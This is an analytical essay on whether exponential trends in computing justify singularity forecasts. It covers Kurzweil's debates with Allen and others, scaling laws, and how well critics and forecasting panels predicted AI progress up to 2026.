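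A small change in the doubling time has large effects over several decades. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, described the common expectation that a computer would match the brain's raw computing power within twenty to thirty years, assuming a doubling every 1.5 years. Over thirty years, a doubling time of 2.1 years instead of 1.5 would leave computers about fifty times less powerful than forecast. Hutter thought Moore's law could continue for many more decades, as long as people wanted more computing power, because computers were still far from the limits of physics. But a distant limit shows only that further progress is possible, not how much effort each step will take.

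That effort has been rising. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which suggests that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. If so, the amount of research has to double every thirteen years just to keep technology growing at a constant rate. Moore's law could look smooth on a graph while companies worked ever harder to maintain it. This is a reason to track a trend's inputs as well as its outputs.

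Higher spending now also provides some of the growth in computing power that used to come from better chips. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.4-fold a year between 2009 and 2023. Most of the difference must come from developers buying more chips and using them for longer. This growth can continue only while investors are willing to pay for it, so extending it for twenty years means forecasting budgets as well as technology.

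An exponential trend can also fail because progress speeds up. Hutter quotes an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that starts from computing speed doubling every two years. If AI systems did the research and ran on the chips they designed, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast. The next doubling would take one year, then six months, then three, so progress would outpace Moore's law. The argument assumes that research speeds up as much as the researchers' thinking does, which would not be true if they had to wait for factories and experiments. Even so, simple extrapolation can't show what would happen if machines took over the research, because people did the research behind the existing record.

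### Does the singularity always look near?

The writer Kevin Kelly raised a different objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium. He argued that the point where exponential growth seems to shoot up to infinity will always be "just about now". On an ordinary graph that ends today, the most recent doubling accounts for half the height, so the curve looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge. A graph drawn ten doublings earlier would have had exactly the same shape. Where the curve appears to take off therefore depends on the graph's end date and scale.

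In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential looks the same at every point. He wrote that his singularity is like a black hole's event horizon and does not involve infinity. He argued that smooth growth can still have sudden effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, it was changing the world as it grew from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million, although the curve had the same shape.

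This is a good answer to the claim that nothing special can happen on an exponential. But Kelly's main point still holds, because no one can work out from the shape of the curve when it will reach the important level. Kurzweil has to get that level from somewhere else, such as his estimate of the brain's computing capacity.

Kelly also criticized a chart that Kurzweil called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots how long ago each milestone in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The chart stopped about thirty years before the present. Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line to the present, and Kelly observes in his essay (reprinted in Veneer Magazine) that the result suggests the singularity is happening now.

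Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid", and he was right about the axes, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present never reaches today. Equal steps along it go from 1,000 years ago to 100, 10, 1 and then ever smaller fractions of a year. He said people may extend a straight line only when time is on an ordinary scale and the growing quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that new methods will be available to keep the growth going. He said the milestone chart was meant only to show that change has accelerated.

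Even that more modest conclusion depends on who chose the milestones. Hutter warns readers of Kurzweil's plots about data selection, a point he credits to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. People remember more events from the recent past and divide them more finely. Suppose someone lists one milestone from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which give a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian in the year 1500 who chose events in the same way would have concluded that history was accelerating towards 1500. Combining several people's lists does not solve the problem if those people all remember the recent past better.

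History may well have accelerated, but a milestone chart is weak evidence for it, because the choice of milestones could produce the same line without any acceleration. The record of computing prices is much stronger evidence of a trend, because working out what a calculation cost in 1980 doesn't require deciding whether the invention of printing counts as one milestone or three.

### When does a trend become a law?

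Kurzweil calls his generalization a law, but Popper thought it was a serious mistake to treat a trend as a law. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he distinguished laws, which hold whenever certain conditions are met, from trends, which are facts about what happened at particular times and places. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that support it, so it may persist for centuries and then change within a decade. Popper accepted that people can explain trends and make conditional predictions from them, but he objected to treating trends as if they didn't depend on any conditions.

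He also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could say today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. This argument is strong against forecasts of particular inventions but weaker against forecasts of a rate. Farmer and Lafond could predict roughly how much cheaper solar modules would become without knowing which improvements engineers would make.

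Long before anyone used the word "singularity" in this sense, the historian Henry Adams made the mistake Popper had in mind. Fisher and Severini describe how in 1904 he worked out how quickly coal production was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He later applied the law to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The trend in coal was real, but Adams had no good reason to expect human thought to follow it.

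Kurzweil has far better data than Adams, but he extends his law even further. He applies it to the growth of order since the Big Bang and has called the Singularity humanity's destiny. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses him of unscientific historicism, the belief that history follows a course that people can discover and project forward. Snooks is open to long-range models of history but thinks they need a better account of what drives change.

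Fisher and Severini argue more broadly that people who consider an AI transformation inevitable must be certain of three things: that machines can be intelligent and people can recognize when they are, that the process of history stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Technical knowledge about current AI cannot establish all three, and they conclude that such certainty resembles faith more than science. They find the same pattern in newer writers such as Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, falling costs and company incentives. The difference matters because demand and incentives can change.

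The criticism is convincing against claims of inevitability but doesn't apply to claims of probability, and Fisher and Severini accept that the weaker versions are easier to defend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, made his forecast conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being possible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini's third requirement is also stricter than a forecast of AGI needs. If AGI needed ten more doublings of some quantity, it would not matter whether growth stopped after the twelfth.

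Fisher and Severini add that belief in the trend can help keep it going. If governments and companies are convinced that AGI is coming, each has a reason to spend heavily to get there first, and their spending makes AGI more likely. Chip companies had done something similar when they raced to beat the industry's schedule for Moore's law. Such a trend has a known cause, but that cause is partly confidence, so the trend could end long before engineers reach any physical limit if investors lose confidence.

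## Does growth in computing power imply growth in intelligence?

More computing power lets a machine do more calculations per second, but someone still has to find a program that turns the calculations into intelligence. Kurzweil agrees that hardware alone isn't enough. In October 2011, he debated Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in *Technology Review* over whether the software would arrive in time.

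### Allen's argument from software

Allen wrote his essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, with his colleague Mark Greaves. Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it was a very long way off. They doubted that trends in computing would continue forever, but their main argument works even if the hardware arrives on schedule:

1. Human-level AI needs better software, because running today's programs faster won't produce it.
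2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. Scientists have barely begun to gain this understanding, and they are not gaining it exponentially faster.
4. Therefore the singularity will not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves defend the third premise with what they call the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Breakthroughs also come irregularly, and some force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled. More detailed brain scans would not remove the problem. In their essay, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* covers, Allen and Greaves point out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies.

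The second premise is the weakest. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, so understanding can't be necessary. Allen and Greaves did consider other routes. AI Impacts divides their argument into three cases: understanding the brain, copying it, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought copying a brain would still require knowing how its parts behave, and that AI research faced its own complexity brake. Their evidence about AI included Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that Allen called its knowledge brittle and limited to one domain.

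AI Impacts objects that these claims are too qualitative to settle the question. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, one can't tell whether 34 years is long enough without measuring both the speed and the distance.

### How well did Kurzweil answer?

In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written partly to answer the objection that software was "stuck in the mud". To show that software improves, he quoted an example from a 2010 report by President Obama's science advisers. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

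Kurzweil's example is good evidence against the view that only hardware improves. But the engineers in that example knew exactly what problem they wanted to solve and found faster ways to solve it. Allen's complaint was that nobody knew what program to write for general intelligence, and the example doesn't address that.

Kurzweil also defended his law of accelerating returns against Allen's remark that it is not a physical law. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) includes his comparison with a gas, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. The comparison is weak because chance movements cancel out in a gas due to its enormous number of molecules. Far fewer companies develop computer chips, and a recession or a shortage can affect them all at once. Farmer and Lafond found that such shocks to technology costs persist rather than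 cancel out.

Kurzweil's most original reply concerns the genome. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves had written that evolution shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing, unlike the identical transistors in a computer. Kurzweil answered that if every circuit were unique, the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to describe, but the genome, which contains the design, is far smaller. He estimated that it holds about 50 million bytes after removing repetition, according to The NESS (2010), a sceptics' society. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he had given 23 million. With either figure, the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections amount to at least two million for every byte. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, including about a billion similar pattern-recognizing units in the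 cortex.

The calculation shows that the genome can't specify each connection separately, but the brain could still be hard to understand, because a short description can produce very complicated behaviour. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but programmers needed decades to write a program that could beat the best players. A genome also works only inside a living cell, which supplies the machinery for reading it.

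The missing details don't have to come from repetition, either. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers (2010) answered an earlier version of the argument by pointing out that neurons share a general layout but differ individually in ways the genome does not specify. Three years after the exchange with Allen, *The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) reported that scientists still disagreed about whether the cortex repeats a single basic circuit.

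Kurzweil accepted that experience adds a lot of information to the brain, but said that AI systems can learn from experience too. This was a better answer to Allen than the one about repetition, because if a fairly simple design can learn most of what it needs, engineers don't have to understand everything it will eventually know. Kurzweil mentioned the point only in passing and spent more of his reply on how scientists would decode the brain.

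Allen and Kurzweil agreed on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Kurzweil wanted scientists to work out how types of neurons and larger modules process information, and engineers to use those methods in AI. He denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. The economist Robin Hanson noticed this agreement in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* on Overcoming Bias ("ems" are simulated brains). So the two men mostly disagreed about how quickly brain science would advance. In a 2005 passage included in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil claimed that every aspect of reverse engineering the brain was accelerating. Allen saw no such acceleration in understanding, and Kurzweil's evidence of sharper scans and more data could not show that understanding was keeping pace.

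Within days of Allen's essay, Cannon (2011) rejected the shared assumption that understanding had to come first. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, he argued that people can use scans to model systems they don't understand. He was right to question the assumption, although the highly capable AI systems that came later were not built from brain scans either.

### Would smarter machines run away from us?

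Allen doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon. Other critics accept that it may, but doubt that machine intelligence would then grow explosively. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but gave six arguments against runaway growth.

| Walsh's argument | Why growth may not run away | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|
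| Fast-thinking dog | A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess, so speed is not intelligence | Faster computers also let a system learn from far more data |
| Human level is not special | Nothing about human intelligence makes it a natural tipping point | People can do AI research, so a machine that matches them at it can join in |
| Meta-intelligence | Getting better at a task doesn't make a system better at improving how it learns | Improving learning methods is also a task, and a system might learn to do it |
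| Diminishing returns | If each improvement is half the last, intelligence never more than doubles | Nobody has shown that improvements shrink that fast |
| Limits of intelligence | Physical laws, or the nature of complex systems, may set a ceiling | The ceiling may be far above human level |
| Computational complexity | Some problems grow too fast for any computer, and some have no general method of solution | People face the same limits, so a machine can surpass them without solving such problems |

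The last two arguments rule out unlimited intelligence, but they have little bearing on whether machines could far exceed people. The meta-intelligence and diminishing returns arguments are more serious because they concern the proposed mechanism, in which machines improve their own intelligence. Walsh pointed out that better speech and image recognition had not led deep learning systems to improve their own algorithms, and that people had designed every improvement. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it would no longer be an argument if AI systems took over a substantial part of that work.

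Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, tried to quantify diminishing returns with an example, discussed by the AI writer Gwern, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Naam calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. But his calculation assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can only build a mind of intelligence 1, although the team in his example has intelligence 1 and built an AI of intelligence 2. If the calculation is adjusted to match what the team built, successive AIs have intelligence 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and they level off at 4. Naam was right that this kind of difficulty prevents an intelligence explosion, but the AIs still end up twice as intelligent as the first one.

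The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that would have to follow. Advocates typically imagine machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

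Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

The best reply to Thorstad is that machines might take over the research. A program can be copied in minutes, whereas a new researcher takes decades to train, so the number of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of computers. That makes fast growth less extraordinary than it looks, but advocates still have to show that it would last through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad also directs his argument at the strongest version of the thesis, and he accepts that weaker claims about AI and economic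 growth deserve serious consideration. Machines far less than a thousand times as intelligent as people could still change the world unpredictably.

### What if ideas keep getting harder to find?

One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the amount of research in various industries with the progress it produced. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If an industry keeps the same number of researchers and each becomes one-eighteenth as productive, a doubling that used to take two years takes 36 years.

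Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews evidence from many fields and finds that, as with chips, each improvement usually takes more research than the last. Thorstad reports that a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but to less than one in the 2000s. Such findings provide some of the numerical evidence for the complexity brake that Allen's essay lacked, though they concern inventions rather than brain science.

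Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the way Bloom and colleagues measure progress. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each researcher adds nearly 1.8 million times as much density as one did then. Whether research has become less productive therefore depends on whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute gains. Percentages are the right measure for testing a claim of exponential growth, but there is no general reason to prefer them for judging how useful chips are.

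Advocates can also accept that research productivity is falling and point out that chips kept improving exponentially anyway. Falling productivity stops growth only if research effort doesn't rise fast enough to make up for it, and AI systems that do research could raise that effort enormously. Whether they would raise it enough depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

### How did large language models change the argument?

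Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To build one, developers train a neural network to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. When it predicts badly, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose answers a computer can check. They do not write out rules of grammar or reasoning or need a brain scan. Neural networks were loosely inspired by brain cells, but the idea dates from the 1940s and is far less detailed than the science Allen and Kurzweil had in mind.

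The results are much broader than Watson's, since a single model can answer questions in dozens of subjects and solve difficult mathematics problems. This badly weakens Allen's second premise. Without a deep understanding of cognition, engineers created software with many of the abilities he thought would require it. A defender of Allen could say he meant software able to start a singularity, and that the remaining steps may still need brain science. That is possible, but it is a narrower claim than the one he made, and the defender would have to explain why the missing abilities should differ from those engineers have already produced without brain science.

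Allen could still be right that the singularity will not arrive by 2045. If expensive chips or slow experiments prevent it, his forecast will have succeeded even though a central step in his reasoning was wrong. He also judged neuroscience better than Kurzweil, who expected scientists to have worked out the brain's methods by the mid-2020s. They had not done so by 2026. The complexity brake may well be real, but it slows understanding, and AI developers made progress with much less understanding than Allen expected them to need. They still only partly understand how their own models produce answers.

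Kurzweil's reasoning was also partly wrong. He correctly predicted that capable software would follow once researchers had enough computing power, but he expected engineers to learn the necessary methods from the brain. They instead learned most of them by training and testing artificial networks. If AI reaches human level in 2029, he will deserve credit for the date, but the success would be much weaker evidence for his forecasting method, because one of the steps he used to reach the date did not happen. His supporters can fairly say that he expected computing power to matter more than most people did, and that this turned out to be the more important part of his view.

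### What do scaling laws measure?

When Kurzweil answered Allen, neither man could cite a measured relationship between computing power and the performance of a general-purpose AI system. Researchers have since found one. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that for language models the error followed approximately

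L(C) = k · C^(−0.05)

where L is the error, C is the computing power used in training, and k is a constant. The formula applies when developers divide the computing power well between a larger model and more text. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

A millionfold increase in computing power is twenty doublings, which would take about 42 years on a fixed budget if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years. Spending has also been rising, so the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes less than nine years. Better training methods can lower a model's error further without more computing power.

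Scaling laws support Kurzweil's general view that more computing power leads to better AI, but they also show diminishing returns of the kind Walsh described. Each 11% reduction in error takes ten times as much computing power as the last. The formula can't hold forever, because writers often have several reasonable choices for the next word, so some error will always remain. Later versions of the formula include a minimum error for this reason.

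Prediction error does not measure general intelligence. Researchers calculate the error by averaging −ln(p) over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. Every word counts equally, however much thought it takes to predict. Suppose that a text of 1,000 words contains one word that answers a difficult mathematics problem. If a model learns to solve the problem and raises its probability for that word from 1% to 90%, its average error falls by only about 0.0045. Another model might not solve the problem but raise its probability for each of the other 999 words by one-hundredth (from 50% to 50.5%, for example). Its average error falls by about 0.01, more than twice as much.

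In practice, models with lower error have usually been better at other tasks too, which is why companies pay to reduce it. But the size of the improvement varies between tasks, and predicting text doesn't directly test whether a system can carry out a long project or learn an unfamiliar job. There is also no agreed way to convert error into intelligence. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence looks linear if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad discusses the claim that the intelligence of AI systems has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years, and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be true. The figure equals 25 doublings, the number Moore's law gives for chips over the same period. A scaling law can help developers predict the error of their next model, but to predict when AI will be able to do a scientist's job, they also need evidence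 about whether lower error is enough and, if so, how low it must be.

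## Have critics and neutral forecasters predicted AI progress better?

Many predictions about AI by critics and neutral forecasters can now be checked against results. Most forecasters underestimated how much AI systems would improve on capability tests in 2025 and 2026. Their forecasts of small economic effects were more accurate.

### What did the forecasting panel expect?

The most systematic record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) and the public. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. Fewer than a quarter of the experts (63) were computer scientists. The others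 were 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

Some of the panel's questions concern tests with published results, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared his forecasts and other people's with the outcomes.

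| Measure | Date of forecast | Most forecasters expected | Todd expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | End of 2026 | Less than 32% | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | End of 2026 | Well below 23% on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | End of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | End of 2025 | 4% | A range that included 5.7% | 5.7% |
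| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies | End of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion for those two by July 2026 |

On both tests, AI systems passed the scores forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's own *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

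Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between what the old and new paces implied. He also misread small rises in low scores. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months. After another eighteen months, it would reach 25% if it kept gaining five points every six months, but 80% if it kept doubling.

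Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on an earlier tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts in 2022. It finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. But those questions also covered climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, so the result doesn't show that the two groups did equally well on AI. It is also unclear how well accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the institute will study this when the questions about 2030 have answers.

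A group's median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some panelists were therefore much more accurate than the median. The institute also had to correct its report after readers pointed out that it had presented the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities, when the question had asked panelists to predict what the panel itself would later conclude.

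### How far can Todd's comparison be trusted?

Todd has argued for short timelines, and he chose which forecasts to compare. His revenue figure fits press reports from August 2026, when Reuters put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. By his own count, three of his panel forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low.

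The timing of his comparison makes underestimates easier to find. A forecast for the end of 2026 is too low as soon as the score passes it, but nobody can show that it is too high until the year ends. For example, Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion looks too high, but in October the year still had two months left. The forecasts that AI systems have already beaten were still too low, but the full record for 2026 may be less one-sided than the record in October.

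The misses are not independent either, because scores on mathematics, programming and long tasks tend to rise together when a company releases a better model. A panelist who underestimated the general pace of progress would therefore underestimate all three scores, just as several forecasters can be wrong because they share one mistaken estimate of the brain's capacity.

Errors in FrontierMath complicate the comparison. The panelists forecast scores on the original test, but in June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs it, published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Even a perfect system loses marks when the answer key is wrong. On Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, one reason given for expecting a "no" was a suspected error rate of 10%. The answer was no, so forecasters could overestimate progress on this test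 as well as underestimate it. The corrections can't explain the whole gap between forecasts and results, because the score of 40% at the end of 2025 predates them and was already above most forecasts for the end of 2026.

Todd's most surprising finding is that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He says that events they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger gives them a worse record. By August 2026 it had settled three forecasts by company leaders and marked all three as misses:

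- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.

The two verdicts are compatible, because the ledger records whether an event happened by its deadline and Todd measures how late it was. But when an event takes up to three times as long as forecast, the delay is small only if the forecast period was short. At the same ratio, an event forecast for five years away could take fifteen. Nobody yet knows whether company leaders' errors grow in proportion to the forecast period or stay at about a year.

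### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest apparent miss is in research mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000). Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

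The same survey's middle estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2042, twelve years earlier. Both dates could be right, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them has solved. But the gap is another sign that the survey's dates depend heavily on the question asked.

LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025, though the condition they forecast was easier to meet. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

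In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem is to prove either that smooth solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or that they can break down. By late October, according to Todd, nobody had formally validated the result, and validation could take several years. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

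It is therefore too early to call the 2054 forecast a miss. If the proof holds up, the size of the miss depends on how the researchers spread their probabilities over time. For example, someone whose probability rose evenly from zero at the end of 2024 to 50% in 2054 would have given the event only about a 3% chance by September 2026.

Later results make it harder to argue that AI can't do original mathematics, whether or not the Navier–Stokes proof holds up. The AI commentator Zvi, in *AI #189*, reports that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems and to many others, using an average of three hours of computing per question. The Next Web reported that many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, while OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Most open problems are much less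 famous than a Millennium problem, so these solutions do not settle AI Impacts' question. An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, later claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, but this does not settle the question either, because the claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* appeared.

Todd says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

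### What happened to Marcus's wall?

Marcus has been the most persistent critic of the idea that larger models will lead to AGI, and has made public bets on AI's limits. In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that scaling laws, like Moore's law, were only observations and might stop holding. He thought developers would need to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and structures.

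A month later Marcus said more precisely what the wall was. An image generator had drawn ten pictures from a description of a red cube and a blue cube, and none fully matched it. "Compositionality *is* the wall," he wrote in a post that appears on the archive page *Gary Marcus*. Compositionality is the ability to work out a phrase's meaning from its parts and how they fit together. Marcus accepted that AI was progressing in other directions but said there could be no AGI without compositionality.

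Marcus's examples of failure did not last. In 2022 he pointed out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and reports that GPT-4 could do the sum. Later image generators also became much better at arranging objects as users described. Marcus had chosen these failures to illustrate a basic limit, so their disappearance counts against that claim.

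Marcus's claim that scaling would not be enough has held up better. Todd credits recent progress to four things: training on more text, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them use tools and work through tasks in steps. In 2022, "scaling" mostly meant the first of these. If progress needed the other three, he was partly right that larger models trained on more text would fall short.

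In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argued that leading models had improved by using symbolic tools, such as programs that run computer code. He has a point, because running code is symbolic computation, and he had recommended combining neural networks with symbolic tools when many researchers thought it unnecessary. But neural networks still perform most of the functions in these systems, including writing the code. If any model that uses a calculator confirms his theory, the theory rules out very little. His larger claim, that relying mainly on neural networks won't lead to AGI, remains open, and models still make confident mistakes of the kind he warned about.

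### What did Pinker and Alexander disagree about?

The psychologist Steven Pinker took Marcus's side in the 2022 debate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The blunders can show what GPT-3 was unable to do, but the dispute was about how soon a later model would do it.

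The argument resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and said bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than who persuades an audience. He also stood by his view that most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity are preposterous.

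In a passage of the letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He also argues that such a system is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

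Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that if this continues, AI will eventually be more intelligent than people. He says Pinker has doubted further improvement since 2019. In 2023, for instance, Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

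Alexander also argues that different abilities improve together. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which he says found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. He adds that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model, closely matches people's impressions of which models are better. To mock Pinker's argument, he describes a 2017 joke paper claiming that no machine could be larger than a person because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is plainly larger than a person, even though it can be hard to say whether a tall, thin person is larger than a short, fat one.

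This is a strong reply to the claim that comparisons of intelligence make no sense. But it mostly shows that one can rank AI systems, and a forecast needs more than a ranking. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* illustrates this with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. If intelligence scores work like this, they show which model is ahead but not how far ahead, and extending a straight line through them can't give a meaningful forecast date.

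The correlations don't show a single underlying quantity either. In a school with pupils aged five to eighteen, the taller children are usually better at arithmetic, because children grow taller and learn more arithmetic as they get older. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 may be similar, since developers gave the later model more of everything. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* describes a 2006 model of the human mind in which separate abilities help one another develop. The model produces correlated test scores without any general intelligence. Alexander says his argument doesn't depend on a single quantity, and he is right that AI could surpass people at one task after another even if no such quantity exists.

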